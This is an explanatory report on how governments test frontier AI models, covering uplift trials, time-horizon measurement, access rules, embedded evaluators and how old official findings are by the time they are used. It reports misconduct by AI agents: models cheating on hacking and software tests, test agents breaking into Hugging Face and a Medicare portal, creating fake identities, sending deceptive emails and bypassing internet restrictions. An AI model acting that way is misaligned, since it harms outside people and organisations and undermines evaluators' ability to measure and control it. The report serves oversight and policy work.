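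Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

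This is much smaller than the 4.7-fold increase in odds that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found when non-experts only had to write a protocol. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AISI says that novices who used the model more in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in cell culture.

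The trial could overstate or understate the real risk. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and the models are now more than a year old. The researchers warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

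### Cheating and METR's three answers

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model in its analysis had sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the rates over 475 runs per model were 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

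If testers counted cheating as success, it could add at most about 14 points to any of those models' scores. It can distort a time horizon far more. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR worked out the 50% time horizon in three ways:

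| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for work it didn't do, and gives a result far beyond the task lengths that METR's tests can measure reliably. Discarding these attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for fitting the curve. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

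All three numbers also depend on METR spotting the cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as an ordinary success. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another team might get a different cheating rate from the same model.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of roughly four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, this one scoring decision changes the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

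METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, because the scores came from the developer and a trend can't reliably show whether one model is well above it.

For a security agency, some cheating is itself evidence of ability. In UK AISI's tests, one model tried to reach the institute's testing systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, and a scorer would be right to give it a zero for the task. But officials who saw only that score would miss evidence relevant to the model's hacking ability.

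### Why the errors don't cancel

There is no reason to expect errors that understate a model's abilities to cancel out errors that overstate them, because the two have separate causes and affect different models by different amounts.

Suppose two hypothetical models take a coding test in which 16% of the tasks are impossible without inside information, roughly as in SWE-bench Verified. Model A can solve 90% of the fair tasks and has never seen the test, so it scores about 76%. Model B can solve only 85% of the fair tasks, but it remembers enough from training to pass impossible tasks that make up 6% of the test, so it scores about 77%. The impossible tasks make both models look less able than they are, but memorization offsets part of that for model B, so the weaker model scores higher.

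The two errors also matter to different officials, so an average of them would be of little use. An agency worried about a well-funded hacking group should be most concerned about weak elicitation, since the group may have better tools and more computing power than the testers did. A health ministry deciding whether novices could use AI to make a virus should worry more that exam scores overstate how much the AI would help them.

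Trends can be wrong as well. Let $h$ be a model's true time horizon, $\hat h$ the measured one and $k$ the ratio of measured to true. Then

$$\log_2 \hat h = \log_2 h + \log_2 k$$

If $k$, the ratio of the measured horizon to the true one, stays the same, every estimate is wrong by the same proportion and the estimated doubling time is still correct. But suppose the true horizon doubles three times in a year while a fixed token budget causes $k$ to fall from one half to one quarter. The measured horizon then doubles only twice, so officials would estimate a doubling time of six months instead of four. Increasing contamination or undetected cheating would make progress look faster than it is.

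The trend charts from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have another error of this kind. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later checkpoints were better, those scores are too high for their dates, and the charts understate the pace of improvement.

### Should evaluators have to state their assumptions?

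Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators who rely on these tests should require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind them, with outside experts checking the justifications. The two were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions:

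- The testers have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous task it stands for.
- The testers have brought out the abilities that matter.

Test results can understate a model's abilities when the token budget or scaffold limits its performance. High scores can also overstate how much the model would help someone in practice. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that a model that does well on biology questions may still give a novice only modest help in a laboratory. A government that treats high scores as a warning therefore needs to justify that inference too.

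Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, because they can compare their own efforts with what an attacker could do. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting by itself, since it might find methods that no human tester had considered. Tests meant to give early warning about future models also depend on the assumption that milder abilities will appear long enough before dangerous ones for someone to notice.

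They would have regulators stop the development of high-risk systems if the justifications were inadequate. Since they also say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, this rule could halt a great deal of frontier development. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is high may welcome that, while others will see it as far too strict. A government could adopt the requirement to state assumptions without the rule about stopping.

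McFadyen and colleagues propose, more modestly, that evaluators report scores across a range of computing budgets, describe the test conditions, and compare old and new models at matching budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that without details of the elicitation, a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up.

Some developers already disclose part of how they draw out a model's abilities in testing, a process called elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for justifying that its elicitation matches what attackers could do. The developer had listed techniques such as fine-tuning and using several agents together. The reviewers still wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it had used for fine-tuning.

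## What access do governments have to new models?

Once a model is on general sale, a government can test it as any customer can. Before then, officials need the developer to give them access, voluntarily or because a law requires it. The United States and Britain rely on voluntary access. The European Union can legally require access, but mostly to models already on the market.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

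American testers had agreements with developers before President Trump signed the order. NIST had arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*).

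Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a more formal system. It starts with a classified benchmark of hacking ability, on which agencies set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is over the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that was unusually good at designing toxins but ordinary at breaking into computers would not qualify.

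The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days, so a developer that offered three would still comply. The period ends at the first limited release, although press reports often describe it as a review before public launch. If the order had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the government's access period would have come before Project Glasswing.

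A full 30 days would be long enough for the automated tests and expert probing that UK AISI described in 2024, but often too short for experiments with human volunteers, such as Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial.

Section 3 expressly creates no mandatory licence, clearance or permit, and it sets out no procedure for officials to follow if a test alarms them. But the government has other powers, and in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could still leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

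### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, but the administration would not release it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

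Outsiders therefore know about the framework mainly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national-security risks. Her source said the framework did not clearly define either term.

Open-weight models appear to be excluded, though even companies that work with them were unsure whether they could submit one. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Officials can download an open-weight model on the day it comes out, so the exclusion only prevents them from testing it before release. But only a test done before release could change the decision to release the model. The exclusion matters most for American developers, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China would probably not have volunteered their models anyway.

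The government reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible. This deals with the checkpoint problem, since officials test nearly the same model that customers will use. But they see it late, possibly after the company's own staff have been using earlier versions for months. Nolan also cited a report that companies would have to hold a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit their employees' access to it during the review. If so, a company could lose much of the use of its best model for up to a month, which would give it a reason to offer less time.

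The government had seen some unreleased models before the framework existed. It worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

### What the law can compel

The EU's AI Act provides for more access than the American order does. Under Article 91, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, through the developer's servers or by other technical means, and to ask for source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

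The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners that April, the AI Office could ask for access but could not compel it.

Article 92 also limits when the Commission can evaluate a model. The Commission must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then evaluate the model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Article 92 doesn't set up a routine test before release, and its conditions suit an investigation better than a quick check on a model due out in two weeks.

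The Act is even weaker on models that a company doesn't release. According to Recital 97, the duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether this exemption covers a model that writes a company's next product.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency-services office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models used internally. These developers must also publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE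 Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety protocols and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

California and New York can therefore learn what a developer has found, but neither law gives state officials a right to test the model.

Britain has no comparable law. The government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

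These agreements have given Britain access that ordinary customers don't get. As a trusted tester, the AI Security Institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, which lets it measure what the underlying model can do. A legal power to demand access might not secure the same help from a company's engineers. But a company can end a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient, which is most likely when the results are bad.

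### Testing time and conditions

An agreement to share a model doesn't guarantee enough time with it. In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited traffic on that connection.

Suppose a connection can handle 200,000 tokens a minute and three teams share it equally (both figures are invented). Each team gets about 96 million tokens a day. Mythos Preview's ten attempts at "The Last Ones" could use up to 100 million tokens each. If every attempt used the full amount, one team would need more than ten days to repeat all ten.

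With only five days, the team would finish four attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 24% chance of failing all four, compared with about a 3% chance of failing all of ten attempts. So a short test on a slow connection could easily lead officials to believe the model can't carry out the attack.

Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

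Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought the voluntary system led to short testing periods and limited connections, because testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. He was talking about outside evaluators in general, but a government institute without legal powers is in much the same position.

Even with longer access to the finished model, governments would miss much of what it did earlier inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Its example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents carried it out during OpenAI's own safety testing. According to Nolan, OpenAI's security researchers traced the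 episode to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A government test of the finished model would have come too late to catch any of this.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells monitoring software and has since taken on embedded work itself, but the dates in OpenAI's account support the conclusion.

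### When test agents reached real systems

Test agents also broke into outside organisations other than Hugging Face. Anthropic confirmed three such cases in its own testing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems after Irregular, a contractor, set up a test wrongly and left it connected to the internet.

In July, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations 19 times during hacking tests by UK AISI, part of the British government. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nolan reported that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI regards the actions as the product of a few connected behaviours, not as 19 separate incidents.

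The AI Security Institute had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had left internet access on, because a real attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters. Both choices make a test better at finding a model's limits, but they also left few safeguards in place when the models turned to real targets.

An earlier warning about the test environment came in April, when AISI reported on an open-source agent called OpenClaw running inside one of the institute's sandboxes (sealed-off computers for testing). The agent had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, and had reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenClaw didn't attack anyone, but the sandbox revealed more information than its designers intended.

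After the July incident, the institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring. On 1 October it published an account of its security changes and acknowledged that work remained. By then it had tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of misconduct in simulations, where a model can attack what looks like an outside target without harming anyone. Later that month it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

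Companies stopped some of their testing. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing evaluations and training that involved tool use for its most capable models, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access.

Pauses like these are a reasonable response to a test that has harmed outsiders, but they also interrupt the collection of evidence about the models that worry officials most. A government that relies on developers for access has little say in how long a pause lasts.

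### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) found the accord very similar to the voluntary commitments of 2023, except that companies now agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm.

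The first arrangements differ a good deal in size and purpose:

| Company | Evaluator | Team or duration | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | six staff | risks from Anthropic's models and practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | not given | chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | six people for four months | whether models could secretly work against their developers |
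| OpenAI | METR | not given | misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) |
| OpenAI | Transluce | six weeks | the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | not given | models' inner workings during training |

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to what the companies promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had begun work and would publish its results. The six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but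 can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has much less freedom and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with tighter terms. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual-property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, which is long enough to review a set of tests but probably not to follow a model through training.

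Under one rule, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers might still not learn what the problem was.

In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. Transluce and Apollo are doing useful work, but they have to leave after six weeks and get the company's approval before talking to a colleague, which employees don't usually have to do.

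Investigators need time on site because the records are so large. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days at first and six in total. They had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents far less reliable than human researchers.

Independence is another difficulty, because companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

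None of these evaluators works for a government. Officials may learn more from a METR report than from a month with a finished model, but they will see only what METR can publish, and only after it is published. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a committee of each company's own board meet by the end of January to review compliance.

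### A test that needed no permission

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, used paid accounts to test the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed this kind of customer-level testing in 2021.

The GAO published its results in November. All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account. But in less than 12 hours, each also produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, and outside experts judged the resulting plans workable, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported.

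The GAO ran one test on each model, using two different scenarios. That is enough to show that each company's safeguards could fail, but it provides little evidence of how often they fail or which chatbot is safest. Anthropic objected to any comparison between models for this reason. It also pointed out that the GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so the tests can't show how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could have found elsewhere. Hong and colleagues' trial included such a group.

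All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI reviewed the requests with GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, and said the model refused the prompts behind three responses that had broken the company's policies. The GAO could check that claim as before, by opening an account.

UK AISI's tests with the filters off measure a model's underlying ability. The GAO tested what a paying customer could get from the finished product, safeguards included, and no company could shorten the test or limit what the GAO published. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the study, said she would look into requiring more rigorous safety testing.

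## How old is an official finding by the time it is used?

Testers who get a model early still need time to test it, and officials may not read or act on the results until much later. The assessment lag builds up over six stages. A company uses a new model internally and then gives testers access. The testers run their tests, write up the results, and publish them or pass them to other officials. Finally, someone uses the results to make a decision.

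### Where the time goes

Outsiders know least about the first stage. METR had unusual access to it in 2026, when its staff studied internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report of 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

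On Anthropic's index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 the company gave when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR explained that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A government that tested every public model on its release day would therefore have underestimated Anthropic's best systems, and probably its rate of progress too. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so officials reading the public version got a recent estimate they couldn't check.

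Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, compares official testing with checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he points out that chip makers measure at every step, so they learn which step failed while they can still fix it. He puts the release cycle for frontier AI at about six months. On that schedule, if a finding takes two months to reach an official, a third of the time before the next model's release has already passed.

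Testing can be fairly quick. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the thousand or so runs behind one time horizon should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Testers have to get the model working, choose a scaffold, restart runs when equipment or tasks fail, and review suspected cheating by hand. METR also skips some models because it has too few staff. In mid-August 2026, its page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

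When a government can test a model before release, its findings can be ready for the public at launch. UK AISI's results on GPT-5.5's capabilities were available when OpenAI launched the model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had also found a way past the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute wasn't able to verify the final version, so its finding about them was out of date by launch day.

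### Dates for five findings

The table sets out what is known about the timing of five official findings. Blank cells are unknown dates.

| Finding | Company using the model | Testers get access | Tests run | Results written up | Published or passed on | Used in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (UK AISI) | by early March 2026 | | | | by 14 April 2026 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | | week of 20 April 2026 | April 2026 | | 1 May 2026 | |
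| *Frontier AI Trends Report* (UK AISI) | | | from November 2023 | | December 2025 | |
| Four chatbots (GAO) | | already on sale | spring 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 | Senate hearing, January 2027 at the earliest |
| International AI Safety Report, interim edition | | | | | 17 May 2024 | |

For Mythos Preview, the longest known stage was Anthropic's own testing. The company announced the model on 7 April, and that day its red team, the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses, published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The post described what the team had found over the past month, so Anthropic must have been testing the model by early March. UK AISI's results were public by 14 April, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), so the public waited at most a week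 for them after the announcement. AISI may have had the model for part of the month before the announcement, but it gives no access or testing dates.

Even this quick finding was soon out of date. On 13 May the institute published its results for the newer checkpoint (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An official who relied on the April result in late May would have been using a finding about a weaker version of the same model.

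The American test of DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as fast. DeepSeek released the model in the week of 20 April, and CAISI (2026) tested it that month and published the results on 1 May. The model is open-weight, so CAISI did not have to negotiate access, and could test it and write up the results in less than two weeks. The longest stage was probably DeepSeek's own use of the model before release, but there are no dates for it.

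Most of the delay in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was in publishing. Its oldest results were about two years old when the public saw them. The AI Security Institute had been sharing results with British government officials, so they didn't have to wait as long, but most members of Parliament and the public did. The newest results included a chart in the institute's summary that used data from the third quarter of 2025, which was about three to six months old at publication. The institute said it would publish regular editions. In late November 2026, its blog still listed no second edition, although it had covered individual models and topics in shorter posts.

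The GAO spent the longest time writing up its results. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) puts the tests in May, about five months before the date on the report. In that time the GAO had outside experts check the attack plans and collected written replies from the companies. It then took another month to release the report. Senator Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans to hold one of its first hearings in the new Congress on AI risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The tests will be about eight months old by then.

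The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time. OpenAI said the tests covered an older version of ChatGPT, in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Old findings about safeguards can make a product look more dangerous than it now is, while old findings about capability usually make the best models look weaker than they are.

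The International AI Safety Report began as a scientific review chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and coordinated by UK AISI. It summarises other people's research, so its delay adds to theirs. To use invented figures, if a team takes six months to publish a result and the reviewers need another four to include it, the result is ten months old when the review comes out. The dates in the table don't show which step took longest for the interim edition.

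### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

News of an incident can take even longer to reach a government than a test result does. On 18 June 2026 US time, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending.

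Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the news through nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't read the message until the next afternoon.
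- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw, told Australia's electronic intelligence agency and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the minister responsible for the agency had her staff tell the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in the same day.

The longest stage was the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but also said an investigation would look at why government systems had failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

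OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it waited so that it could finish investigating and give a detailed account. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. That seems right, because the portal was still online and still had the flaw. The agency confirmed the problem and shut the portal down within five days of receiving the email. A short warning on 12 August might have let it do so about a month earlier.

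The last nine days of the delay occurred inside the government. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and its security staff focused on checking and fixing the flaw. That was sensible for the portal, but it meant that the institute responsible for understanding AI agents learned of the break-in three months after it happened, and only after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute.

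### Converting delay into capability

A delay matters more when the best models are improving faster. A finding $L$ months old understates the time horizon by a factor of $2^{L/D}$, where $D$ is the doubling time in months. Estimates of $D$ vary mainly because they cover different periods. METR's first estimate, based on models going back to 2019, was about seven months. METR (2026) later put it at 89 days for models released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before its November update.

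| Age of the finding | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 17 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

Four months is probably the safest of the three figures for 2026. The seven-month figure relies heavily on early, slower years. The 89-day figure is from January, before METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. It would be slightly longer if the correction lowered the newest results.

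Comparing two real models gives a similar result. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 eight months later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts their time horizons at 40 minutes and 3 hours. An official who still took o1 as the state of the art when GPT-5 came out would have underestimated the state-of-the-art time horizon by a factor of 4.5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score, provides another measure of the same eight months. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so an eight-month-old finding is about 10 points too low. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Ten points would then be two doublings, or a factor of four, the same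 as with a four-month doubling time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured, but it does show that the two scales are consistent. It also shows that a 10-point gap is larger than it may sound to someone used to percentages.

### Limits of the conversion

How much danger a fourfold increase in time horizon adds depends on where the horizon started. Suppose an attack takes an expert 20 hours. A model whose horizon grows from 5 to 20 minutes is still very unlikely to complete it, while one whose horizon grows from 10 to 40 hours may go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Only the second increase would give a security agency much reason to change its advice. Officials therefore need to know how old a finding is and how close the measured horizon was to a level that would change their advice.

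The trend may also slow down or speed up. METR finds that an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line. It has seen no slowdown so far, but that is little help in predicting when one might come, because a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. METR notes that small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different estimates of where such a curve will level off. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat UK AISI's trend for hacking tasks, it wasn't clear whether they had started a faster trend or were a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

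The starting measurement can be more uncertain than the correction for age. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until November. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is about a 13-fold range, as much as the horizon would grow in 15 months if it doubled every four months. Multiplying the 12-hour estimate by four to correct for age gives 48 hours, but the true starting point could easily have been half or twice as long, which would make the result 24 or 96 hours.

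METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A doubling time based on tasks that a computer can mark may not apply to this kind of work.

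Naam argues that the charts are also badly misleading about ordinary research work. He compared projections from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, he estimates that models at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The projection was 33 times as long. For Google, he estimates about nine minutes, and the projection was 41 times as long.

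This is a strong objection to using a time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. It matters less for the cost of delay, which depends on how fast performance changes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
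|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so by this measure the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. These are the company's own estimates, and at 80% success Naam finds much slower growth than the forecasts predicted. Still, the company's estimates suggest that a seven-month-old finding about real work would also be seriously out of date, though perhaps by less than test scores imply.

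### Why faster progress makes the same delay worse

Suppose an agency takes eight months to produce a finding. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, the finding is too low by a factor of two when it comes out. Halving the doubling time squares that factor, so if the doubling time falls to four months, the finding is too low by a factor of four, even though the agency is no slower. To keep the factor at two, the agency would have to produce findings in four months.

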